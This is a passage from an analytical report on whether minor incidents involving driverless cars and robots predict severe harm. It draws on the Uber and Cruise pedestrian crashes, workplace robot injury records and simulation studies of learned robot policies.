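None of these incidents resembled the fatal crash. The closest was probably the one with the bent post, because the car failed to avoid something in its path, but an engineer would not have learned much from it about people crossing a road. The fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Even if it had never hit a pedestrian there, the zero-event rule would have ruled out only a rate above about one in 17,000 runs, and that record would have included runs in which an attentive operator took over.

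NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software failed. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

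The software then delayed its planned braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Needless hard braking makes other drivers more likely to run into the back of the car, which was the most common incident in Uber's record. The delay may therefore have prevented some minor crashes while making a fatal one more likely. With the mobile arm, the opposite approach of braking harder also reduced minor incidents (bumps) but increased severe ones (topplings). A count of minor incidents would have been misleading in both cases.

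Uber's cars could have recorded useful precursors, but these would not have been crashes. An engineer could have searched the logs for cases in which the software kept changing its classification of a person approaching the car's path, or for emergencies in which the delay postponed braking. If the operator took over in time or the person stepped back, the event would have caused no harm and would not have appeared in a list of 37 crashes.

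### Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the taxi had correctly detected and tracked her before the impact. The taxi hit her and stopped. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes how the taxi then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but that the software neither classified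 nor tracked them.

Cruise's cars had less serious problems before the dragging. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* records that regulators began investigating the cars' hard braking in December 2022 because it risked causing rear-end collisions. In March 2023 a Cruise car collided with a city bus, which led to the recall described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. These problems were reasons to check how the cars braked and followed other vehicles, but they gave no indication of what a car would do after hitting someone. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, did not open an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians until after the dragging, when it cited two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

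Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. The manoeuvre that injured the woman would therefore have looked like good driving after most minor collisions. Those collisions could still have been informative if Cruise had checked after each one whether the software had correctly identified what the car hit and where. A front impact logged as a side impact would have been a true precursor even if it only scratched a bumper.

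Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that the old software could cause another such collision, possibly with a serious injury, about once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Even the lower rate is close to Waymo's rate for all serious-injury crashes, about one per 90 million miles. To rule out the lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without such a collision, more than Waymo has ever driven. Testing how the software responds to a person under the car would have found the defect much faster.

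The case also shows that how complete an incident record is depends on the company that keeps it. Electrek reports that over 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, yet Cruise did not tell the officials about it. Cruise later said that California's motor vehicle department had cited this failure when it suspended the company's driverless permits.

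### What carries over to robots that handle objects

Waymo's record is a reason for the mobile arm's maker not to borrow a severity ratio from human workers who carry boxes in the same warehouse. The ratio for human drivers was off by a factor of about three when applied to Waymo's cars on the same streets. It overestimated severe crashes because Waymo's software happened to be best at preventing the most violent ones. A borrowed ratio would underestimate severe harm from a robot that avoided light contacts but still toppled.

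Waymo publishes exposure, severity and crash type together, a practice that would suit robots well. The totals alone would not have shown that intersection crashes fell by 96% and front-to-rear crashes by half. A robot maker could publish hours of operation along with separate counts of dropped boxes, contacts, near-topplings and pinnings.

The 61-to-1 ratio has little relevance to a warehouse because it reflects seat belts, crumple zones and other people's driving. In the IIHS sample, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 22 of the 159 more serious crashes, and only 39 of all 736 reports involved contact with a pedestrian. A mobile arm works beside people who have no such protection, and in a collision it will usually strike the person rather than be struck. It can also drop a load or topple, and neither has a close equivalent in a taxi's crash record.

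Software updates make crash records harder to interpret. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and uses separate tests to decide whether a new release is ready. Its record is therefore strong evidence of how safe its releases have been on average, but weaker evidence about the latest one. A robot maker with a thousandth of the exposure would have to rely even more on tests of each new policy.

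A robot's actions after contact matter at least as much as those of Cruise's taxi did. Stopping dead would have been right when a woman was under the car, but a mobile arm that stops while pressing someone against a rack may keep crushing them, and one that pulls back may drag them or drop its box on them. After every light contact, the company could check whether the robot detected that it had touched a person, which part of the robot had touched them, and whether its next movement would have been safe if the person had been trapped.

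## Injury records of industrial and mobile robots

Factory robots have injured people for much longer than driverless cars have. In 1979 a robot arm that fetched parts at an American car plant struck and killed a worker, then kept running for half an hour before anyone found the body. Injury records from factory robots contain useful information about how robots kill and maim people, but almost none about near misses or exposure, which limits their use for estimating a severity ratio that would suit a warehouse robot.

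### Three American records and a Korean one

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots in a federal census of fatal work injuries. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the case descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA after a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and 23 involved mobile ones. The reporting threshold is close to the definition of severe harm used for the mobile arm.

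Workers' compensation claims include much milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. In 917 of them, the worker needed no more than medical care and a week off work. The other 159 workers missed at least eight days, including six who could never work again and one who died.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) collects 369 accidents in which robots injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. It does not state how severe an injury had to be to be included.

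### Crushing deaths and everyday injuries

The most striking difference between the deaths and the Ohio claims is in the type of contact.

| Type of event | American deaths | Korean accidents | Ohio claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in or crushed by equipment | 61% | 52% | 13% |
| Struck by something or bumping into it | 12% | 40% | 43% |
| Everything else | 27% | 9% | 43% |

Layne used the same federal coding system as Suresh and colleagues, so "caught" means the same thing in both American columns. If the deaths and claims had come from the same workplaces, getting caught would be about ten times as likely to kill someone as the other events. With only 41 deaths, the true share that involved getting caught could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, but even 45% is more than three times the share among claims.

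On the measure D, where 0 means identical profiles, the deaths and claims differ by at least 0.61. The causes of fatal and non-fatal accidents in the Finnish study differed by 0.14. Wright objected that similar comparisons used types of accident rather than causes. The same is true of the comparison between deaths and claims, so the gap doesn't refute the common-cause claim. It does mean that most events in a total count of robot injuries are unlike the ones that kill.

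Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with how a robot moves. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts or loading a machine. The robot had no power in 28% of the claims where reviewers could tell whether it was powered. In at least 78% of the deaths, by contrast, the robot hit or crushed the victim while moving under its own power.

Falls, slips and trips are an exception to the pattern of slight injuries. They made up 11% of the Ohio claims but 30% of the cost. The median fall cost only $767, however, and five falls at construction sites accounted for about half the cost of all falls. A robot maker that studied only how its machine moves would miss injuries to technicians who fall off it.

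### Hands, heads and feet

Hand injuries occur at every level of severity. Hands were the most common site of injury in the Korean data (31%), ahead of the head and face (24%) and the neck, shoulders and chest (22%). The severe accidents with stationary robots that Sanders and colleagues studied mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. In Ohio, fractures of the arm and hand outnumbered those of the head, neck and trunk by 44 to 15. Blows to the head or chest therefore seem to account for a larger share of severe harm than of ordinary injuries.

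Reporting rules explain some of the difference. Fewer than five of the Ohio claims included an amputation, but amputations are prominent in the federal reports, which cover the loss of a fingertip but not a broken hand that needs no hospital admission.

Mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet. For the mobile arm, these are the severe injuries that most closely match minor ones, because its base could bruise a shin in one collision and break it in another. One Ohio worker hurt a hand in a similar way when the wheel of an automated vehicle moved as the worker reached under it for a safety switch. Mobile robots account for 6% of the Ohio claims, 17% of the deaths and 30% of the severe injury reports. These higher shares may mean that mobile robots are more dangerous than fixed arms when they hit someone, but the severe injury reports are also the most recent of the three records, and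 mobile robots have presumably become more common.

### Clearing jams and restarting

At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) occurred during maintenance of the robot. The true share is probably higher, because older case descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the type of maintenance, 12 involve clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

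In Korea, 43% of accidents happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation. The last figure makes the difference from the deaths look larger than it is. According to Lee and colleagues, the accidents "in operation" mostly happened during abnormal work, such as removing foreign matter without properly stopping the robot. An American investigator might well have classified that work as maintenance. The Ohio study did not classify claims by task, so it doesn't show whether slight injuries also cluster around jams.

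Fatal accidents often happen when a worker goes within reach of a robot that still has power and the robot moves. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. Entering a dangerous place was the direct cause of 148 of the 369 Korean accidents. Most such entries presumably hurt nobody, which makes them good candidates for precursors. A company could log every time someone reaches into the mobile arm while its motors have power, even if the robot touches no one and there is no injury to record.

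The Korean study is less helpful about deeper causes. It used a method based on Frank Bird's ideas and listed inadequate physical capability as a root cause in 335 cases. Because this category covers 91% of the accidents, it can hardly distinguish the severe ones from the rest.

### Why these counts cannot give a severity ratio

The ratio of claims to deaths depends heavily on which records are compared. Dividing the 1,076 Ohio claims by the 41 deaths Layne found gives 26 claims per death, but those deaths come from the whole country. Using only the six deaths Layne found in Ohio gives about 180. The claims themselves include only one death, which gives a ratio of 1,075 nonfatal claims to one death.

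The last two figures differ partly because Layne's data start nine years earlier and because the claims leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Carmakers, which are among the heaviest users of robots, are often very large. The federal severe injury reports do not cover states that run their own workplace safety programmes, such as Michigan, which had as many robot deaths as Ohio.

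Staying within the Ohio claims avoids these mismatches, but the ratio then depends on where "severe" begins.

| What counts as severe | Claims | Lesser claims per severe one |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight days off work | 159 | 6 |
| Any permanent disability, or death | 77 | 13 |
| Permanent inability to work, or death | 7 | 153 |

The middle row looks closest to the mobile arm's definition of severe harm, but it probably includes some slight impairments, since workers with only a permanent partial disability had a median claim of $5,073, less than half the median for workers who were temporarily unable to work. The bottom row is based on seven people, so allowing only for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 75 to almost 400.

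The Ohio ratio may also have changed over time. Over the 20 years, claims with at least eight days off work fell by 61% and minor claims fell by 48%, so the number of minor claims per longer absence rose by about a third. There were so few longer absences that chance could explain the change.

Finding the cases is another source of error. Reviewers in Ohio had one to three sentences about each injury, and confirmed that a robot was involved in fewer than half of the 2,399 claims their keyword search found. Investigators in Washington State also use keywords to find robot injuries, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. For deaths, federal staff combine several documents, such as medical examiners' reports and news reports. A robot is therefore more likely to be mentioned in the description of a death than of a cut hand, which would make the ratio of minor to severe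 injuries look too low.

None of the four studies reports hours of exposure. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate injury rates per worker, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer. The world's factories now have 5 million robots, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026), but a count of machines doesn't show how long they run or how often people come near them.

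Running hours would not be enough either. Suppose a fenced arm runs for 6,000 hours a year, technicians spend 20 of those hours inside the fence, and the arm can hurt people only there. Its injury rate per running hour is then 300 times lower than its rate per hour with someone in reach. The mobile arm works near people all day, so applying the fenced arm's rate per running hour to it would make it look much safer than it is.

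The most basic gap in all four records is the absence of near misses, which form the bottom of the triangle. The records include only injuries and claims of injury, so a robot arm that narrowly misses a worker's head does not appear in any of them. They provide some evidence about the ratio of slight to severe injuries, but none about how many near misses precede either.

### What happened when warehouses added robots

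A study of warehouses gives better evidence about how robots change the severity ratio, because it compares severe and non-severe injuries at the same type of workplace. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The number of non-severe injuries per severe one was therefore almost three times as high with robots. Using non-severe injuries as a surrogate for severe ones would have wrongly indicated a 77% rise in severe injuries.

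The injury thresholds for warehouses are lower than those for the mobile arm. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) counts an injury as severe if it made someone miss work. Non-severe injuries included sprains and repetitive strain that often led to lighter duties. The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, but the remaining jobs became faster and more repetitive. Some workers reported targets two to three times as high as at warehouses without robots. Most of these injuries presumably involved no contact with a robot, so the study provides little evidence about how robots injure people directly.

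By contrast, a coalition of unions put the 2019 rate of serious injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses at 7.9 per 100 workers, over 54% higher than at its other warehouses, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*. If the coalition's count of "serious" injuries includes those that led to lighter duties, the two findings conflict less than they seem to. A simple comparison of sites also cannot separate the effect of robots from other differences between the warehouses.

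### From fenced arms to learned policies

Most of the robots in these records were stationary, including 83% of those in the fatal cases and 87% of those in the Ohio claims. Layne thought most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which typically repeat programmed movements inside a cage. The Ohio study classed 76% of its claims as collaborative, but the robots in those claims may not all have been built to work beside people. The study applied the label to uses such as welding and assembly, and claims were more frequent in the early 2000s, well before robots built for that purpose became common.

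Some lessons from these machines should apply to the mobile arm. A motor that keeps pushing can crush a person's chest even at low speed, whether its movements are programmed or generated by a learned policy. People also still have to clear jams and clean sensors, and cutting the power before they reach in protects them in either case.

The ratio of minor to severe injuries is much less likely to carry over from traditional arms to mobile ones. A fence prevents nearly all contact with a traditional arm, which usually cannot detect a person it hits. The mobile arm has no fence and is designed to detect and avoid people, so it should have many more light contacts. It can also injure someone because it failed to detect them, a type of failure that the old records barely cover. Investigators can replay a programmed movement to see exactly what hit the victim, but a learned policy might move differently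 the next time because the camera images would differ slightly.

In November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency where Layne worked, asked the public which hazards of humanoid robots deserve the most attention and what tests would show how safe these robots are in realistic conditions (Occupational Health & Safety, *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots*, 2026). It said that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer these questions. The notice proposes no rules, and comments are open until February 2027.

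### Humanoid, delivery and household robots

The four records end between 2017 and 2022, before humanoids had done much commercial work. Most humanoids still operate in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses (Digital Journal, *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, 2026), but that is changing. In September 2026 Agility, the maker of Digit, unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) called a milestone for the industry. Research on humanoid safety is growing too, but Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

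If a robot cuts off a worker's finger in an American factory, the employer must report it, whether the robot is a humanoid or a welding robot. If a humanoid falls over and narrowly misses a worker, the employer does not have to report it under the same rule, whereas operators of driverless cars must report some crashes that injure nobody. The four records also cover only people hurt at work, so they would omit a child injured by a household robot or a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot.

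News reports fill the gap haphazardly. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that several delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago in late summer 2026 after what their operator, Coco, called a deployment error. The robots had all changed route at once while leaving their station, and a passing runner filmed them. The usual statistical limits on the rate of rare events assume that incidents are independent, but here one error affected several robots at once. Counting each robot as a separate incident would exaggerate how much the company had learned about its software's faults.

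To estimate a severity ratio for any of these robots, researchers would need records of near misses and injuries from the same fleet, sorted by hazard, and the hours people spent within the robots' reach. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should also include the robot's model number. For a robot with a learned policy, researchers would also need the software version.

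## Whether a learned policy's small and severe failures share causes

Learned policies controlled few of the robots in the injury records, so most evidence about how these policies fail comes from simulation. Simulated tests usually count failed tasks or collisions and seldom grade how badly a collision would have hurt someone. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether small and severe failures share causes.

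### One error with many possible outcomes

The causes of a policy's error can be largely separate from the factors that determine how much harm it does. Suppose the mobile arm misjudges a distance and closes its gripper too early. If nobody is near, the gripper misses the box. If a worker is steadying the box, the gripper might nudge their sleeve or crush their hand. The outcome depends on the arm's speed, its load and the position of the worker's hand, none of which caused the error.

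*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a driverless car in which a perception failure can lead to either a minor or a serious accident. The probability of such a failure, set at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, significantly affected the probability of accidents. But the researchers built the link between perception failures and both kinds of accident into the model, so the result illustrates shared causes and does not test for them.

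In one simulated driving test, minor and severe failures appear to share a cause that nobody deliberately built in. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes about 3,500 attempted laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, by a driving system that crashed about once every 330 miles. At a small roundabout, other cars sometimes edged into the system's path. The system adjusted its course but did not yield, since it had the right of way, and this behavior caused several crashes. If the other car gave way in time, the same behavior would presumably have caused only a near miss.

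Companies sometimes fix a fault after a minor event because the same fault could cause more harm next time. *Siamese Network with Dual Attention for EEG-Driven Social Learning* (2025) cites Cruise's recall of 300 robotaxis after a low-impact rear-end collision. Such a recall makes sense if the fault could cause a violent crash at higher speed, even if most minor collisions are unrelated to violent ones.

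### FailBench and the consequences of a dropped object

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, separate a failure from its consequences explicitly. They define the impact of a failure as

impact = P(harmful contact, given a failure) × severity

and add this up over the objects and people near the robot. They do the same for three parts of the robot, namely its body, whatever it carries and the contents of any container. Hot coffee gets a higher severity than iced water even if a spill is equally likely. A robot can use the total to choose a path that keeps a dangerous load away from people, without making drops any rarer.

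The researchers' simulator, FailBench, has a list of 19 faults, including loose joints, drifting sensors, a weak grip and loss of power. The published experiment covers only dropped objects. A robot arm carried an object over a table along four planned paths, with 60 runs for each path and a 25% chance of a drop in each run. The researchers gave some objects on the table a severity of 10 and others a severity of 2.

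| Path | Predicted impact | Average impact in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The prediction was right about the best and worst paths. Paths 1 and 3 had almost the same predicted impact, but their simulated impacts differed eightfold. Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones could explain much of that gap. The same fault did about 20 times as much harm on path 2 as on path 4, and a count of drops would not have shown this difference.

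Minor and severe outcomes share a cause in this experiment by design, because the simulator drops the object at a random moment regardless of what is underneath. A learned policy's errors may be less random. Suppose the mobile arm makes 500,000 approaches to people, 10,000 of them fast and with a heavy box. If it detects someone late on one of those 10,000 approaches, it severely injures them 1 time in 10. Late detection on any other approach causes only a minor incident. In the first row of the table, the arm detects people late in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, whatever it carries. In the second row, heavy boxes partly block the camera and make late detection ten times as likely.

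| | Late detections on ordinary approaches | Late detections on fast, heavy approaches | Severe injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to load | 490 | 10 | 1 |
| Errors more likely with heavy boxes | 490 | 100 | 10 |

Late detection causes every incident in both rows, so the common-cause claim is true of both. But severe injuries are ten times as common in the second row, where the total number of incidents is only 18% higher. Shared causes keep the severity ratio stable only if errors are no more likely in dangerous circumstances than in harmless ones, or if the difference in likelihood stays the same from one version to the next.

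### Misunderstood instructions

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Such a robot can misunderstand an instruction and competently carry out the wrong task. Suppose a worker tells the mobile arm to clear the top shelf, meaning to have the boxes stacked on a pallet, and the arm pushes them off the edge into the aisle. It doesn't fumble a grip or bump into anyone, but a 20-kilogram box could land on someone's head.

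Misunderstandings may be frequent, but most probably just result in a misplaced box. A company would record that as a task error, not a safety incident. Its count of bumps and near misses would then provide little information about this hazard, though its count of wrong deliveries might provide some.

Software that monitors the policy could also miss these errors. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that detects two warning signs: a series of camera images unlike those from successful attempts, and high uncertainty about the next movement. A robot that clears a familiar shelf in the wrong way, with low uncertainty about its movements, might show neither sign.

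*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides failures into erratic ones, in which the policy's planned movements change abruptly, and failures of task progress, in which the robot keeps acting without accomplishing its task. It proposes a separate detector for each and acknowledges that there may be other kinds. The second detector, a vision-language model that monitors the robot, might detect the boxes in the aisle if it interpreted the instruction correctly. These categories describe how the robot behaves, not how badly it could hurt someone, so erratic failures could include both a movement that brushes a sleeve and one that breaks an arm.

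### Goals learned wrongly

A policy can also learn the wrong goal if that goal worked just as well in training. Suppose everyone in the training warehouse wore an orange vest, and the mobile arm learned to keep clear of orange vests instead of people. As long as all the staff wear vests, the two goals produce the same movements and the fault causes no minor incidents. If a visitor comes in without a vest, the robot could hit them at full speed, and that collision could be the first sign of the fault.

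*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) explains how ordinary testing can hide such faults. In one example, two simulated agents had learned to collect a reward. An analyst who tested them only in settings like those from training could have wrongly concluded that both would cope with new settings. The paper recommends deliberately choosing where to place the agent and the reward, then checking whether the agent still collects it. A robot maker could similarly send a dummy without a vest past the arm.

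Minor incidents would still help if the unusual condition occurred occasionally. If one worker in a hundred forgot their vest, the log would soon contain a cluster of late stops. An engineer who sorted near misses by what people were wearing could find the fault, even though the total count would barely change.

### Situations unlike the training data

According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), learned driving methods do well in common scenarios but may fail in dangerous ones, where they have little data to learn from. This is a reason to expect severe failures in situations that produce few minor ones. If shiny plastic wrap confuses the mobile arm's cameras, the arm will bump into wrapped pallets every day, and its developers will soon have enough examples to correct the problem. But people rarely lie on the floor, so if the arm fails to recognize someone there, the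 first incident may be severe.

A learned policy that performs well on average can still fail completely in some situations. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* studied simulated agents that, on average, navigated randomly generated mazes about as well as people. The researchers searched for mazes that defeated the agents and found some surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal.

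An unfamiliar setting can also make a policy fail every task. *ROBOGATE* tested GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, in two simulators. After further training on a standard benchmark's tasks, the model succeeded in 97.65% of the benchmark's tests. In the other simulator, it failed all 68 tasks, though a simple scripted controller completed them all. Each failure was harmless because the gripper just closed on nothing, so many failures in an unfamiliar setting do not necessarily indicate danger to people.

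### Limiters that prevent small contacts until they fail

Suppose a learned policy would make the mobile arm hit someone once every 100 hours, but separate safety software stops the arm whenever someone comes within half a metre. While the software works, nobody gets even a bruise. If its sensor fails unnoticed, the next collision happens at full speed.

If the sensor fails once every 100,000 hours on average and technicians test it every 1,000 hours, about 90% of sensor failures would lead to a collision before the next test, or about one full-speed collision per 110,000 hours. Testing every 24 hours would reduce this to about one per 900,000 hours. With 24-hour testing, an update that made the policy's errors ten times as frequent would make these collisions more than five times as common. The contact record would be empty until the limiter failed, both before and after the update.

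The company could instead count how often the limiter stops the arm, treating each stop as a precursor. Together with the sensor test results, this count would let the company estimate how often an error and a failed limiter coincide. An engineer would have to sort the stops, because some will be false alarms, such as when a worker walks past.

### Retraining that removes frequent errors and adds rare ones

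Henry Liu, the director of Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Developers train the software to solve one problem, and another side of that problem or a new problem appears later. Suppose the mobile arm's maker penalises every bump during training. The policy might learn to lift boxes over people's heads instead of carrying them past at waist height. Bumps would become rare, but a dropped box would be much more likely to kill someone.

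Developers can most easily train away frequent errors. If they leave the rare errors untouched, the number of minor incidents per severe one falls with every round of training. A company that used the ratio from an older version would then underestimate severe harm. The ratio can also rise, as it did when Waymo's software prevented a larger share of serious crashes than of minor ones.

### Predicting a strong policy's failures from a weak one's

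*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018), a DeepMind paper, proposed a way to learn about rare failures from common ones. The agents it tested were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Such agents fail often early in training and rarely at the end. The researchers trained a predictor on the failures of weaker agents, then tested the strong agent mainly in situations where the predicted risk of failure was high. They tried this on a simulated humanoid and on simulated driving. DeepMind (2019) reported that the method found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed completely.

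The method works only if the strong agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weak ones. This assumption resembles the common-cause claim, but it links early failures to late ones instead of minor failures to severe ones. A strong agent's remaining failures could be just as mild as the ones it has overcome.

Suppose the predictor flags 1% of situations, and the strong agent fails in 1 out of 1,000 of these. If it never fails in other situations, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and targeted testing finds a failure about 100 times as fast as random testing. But suppose the agent also has a new fault that makes it fail in 1 out of 20,000 unflagged situations. The true rate is then about 6 in 100,000. A tester who ran 4,750 flagged situations and 250 unflagged ones would have a 99% chance of missing the new fault, and would probably report a rate about six times too low. Reweighting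 the results makes the estimate correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but nearly every individual test would underestimate the rate.

Later work gives the assumption partial support. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a classifier on an agent's failures during training and used it to guide a search for new ones. On a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, the search found 50% more failures than the 2018 sampling method, and more varied ones. So an agent's early failures contain information about its later ones. But the search only generated situations that were valid in training, so it could not find faults that appear outside that range.

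Replaying an agent's past failures exactly is less useful. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) reports that a well-trained agent generally no longer repeats them, because it has already learned from them.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, warn that repairing a policy changes which failures are likely. A developer who checks only the old failures may become overconfident, because the repaired policy can avoid them all and still be vulnerable to others. Their method therefore alternates between repairing the policy and searching for new failures. On a small model car, the repaired policy was five times safer than the original in 20 randomly chosen situations. With so few trials, that could mean one failure instead of five, a difference that chance could explain.

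Failures can also look alike in different policies. *ReAP* (2026) trained a failure monitor on one vision-language-action model and tested it on another without adjusting it. The monitor was somewhat less accurate on the second model, but still fairly close to its original performance. This suggests that a company could reuse a monitor after updating its model, but recognising familiar-looking failures doesn't show how often they occur or how severe they are.

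### Random and systematic failures

Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, ran 5,480 simulated situations on five maps, 20 times each, to find out which failures were random. They tested a small wheeled robot with Nav2, a standard navigation program that is not a learned policy. If the robot failed in all 20 runs of a situation, they treated the failure as systematic.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Failed runs | Share of failures from situations that always failed |
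|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Straying too far from the best path | 609 of 32,323 | 35% |
| Robustness | Misjudging its own position by too much | 5,409 of 31,450 | 33% |
| Safety | Coming too close to an obstacle | 10,065 of 25,966 | 94% |

Safety failures were much more systematic than the others, but the difference may come mostly from the design of the tests, so it may not mean that they had different causes. In the safety tests, the researchers deliberately put obstacles in the robot's path, sometimes making one appear a metre ahead. Many safety failures were mild. The required distance was based on an obstacle's corners, so the robot could fail even when it cleared the flat side of an 80-centimetre box by 20 centimetres.

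The distinction still matters for minor incidents. If the mobile arm always topples on a certain ramp with more than 18 kilograms on board, how often it topples depends on how often someone sends it there with such a load. Minor incidents on level floors, however many there are, would not help the company estimate that. If the arm topples on the ramp only occasionally, depending on small variations in speed, it will probably also lift its wheels there many times without falling, and the company can learn from those near misses.

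Twenty runs are too few to classify failures precisely. A robot that fails 9 times out of 10 in a given situation would still succeed at least once in 88% of such tests, and the failure would then not count as systematic. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would usually not appear.

### Where manipulation failures begin

*ROBOGATE* mapped the conditions in which a robot arm starts to fail at picking up objects. A scripted controller made 10,000 attempts with one arm under widely varying conditions, then 10,000 more in the conditions where it had succeeded 30–70% of the time. Friction and the object's mass mattered most. For an object of m kilograms, the model puts the chance of success at 50% when the coefficient of friction is

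μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram one. (The paper gives 0.62 for the second, which does not match its formula.)

The type of failure changed along with the failure rate. When friction was low, objects kept slipping, and the most common failure was the arm running out of time. Above a coefficient of about 0.77, collisions became the most common failure. A company that fitted grippier pads to stop its robot dropping boxes could therefore find that collisions made up most of the remaining failures. Collisions wouldn't necessarily be more frequent than before, since the other failures would have become rarer.

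*ROBOGATE* also counted collisions and missed grasps for seven vision-language-action models on the same 68 tasks. None of the models completed a single task.

| Model | Missed grasps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6, after further training | 68 | 0 |
| PI0 | 68 | 0 |
| OpenVLA | 68 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.6, original | 60 | 8 |
| Octo-Small | 60 | 8 |
| Octo-Base | 55 | 13 |
| SmolVLA | 2 | 66 |

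Every model failed all 68 tasks, but the number of collisions ranged from 0 to 66, so task failures could not serve as a surrogate for collisions in this test. The two might still be related among robots that complete some tasks, since a test in which task failures don't vary can't show a relationship. SafeStage found that robots often completed a task while violating a safety requirement, which is better evidence that a robot can succeed at a task without being safe.

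Further training reduced GR00T's collisions from eight to zero, which *ROBOGATE* interprets as safer behaviour. But it also cut the average attempt from 64.3 seconds to 2.2. The original model had eight collisions in about 73 minutes, and at that rate the retrained model would be expected to have only about 0.3 in its two and a half minutes. The drop to zero could come entirely from the shorter running time.

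### Training on near misses

In July 2026, University of Michigan Engineering reported that driving software became 90% safer when researchers trained it on near misses as well as crashes. They tested the software at Mcity. Near misses were about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated testing, so they provided far more training data.

The result is some evidence for shared causes. If near misses had nothing in common with crashes, adding them to the training data should not have helped the software avoid crashes. But Liu pointed out that in a near miss the vehicle got through a dangerous situation, so the software may have learned how to escape danger regardless of its cause.

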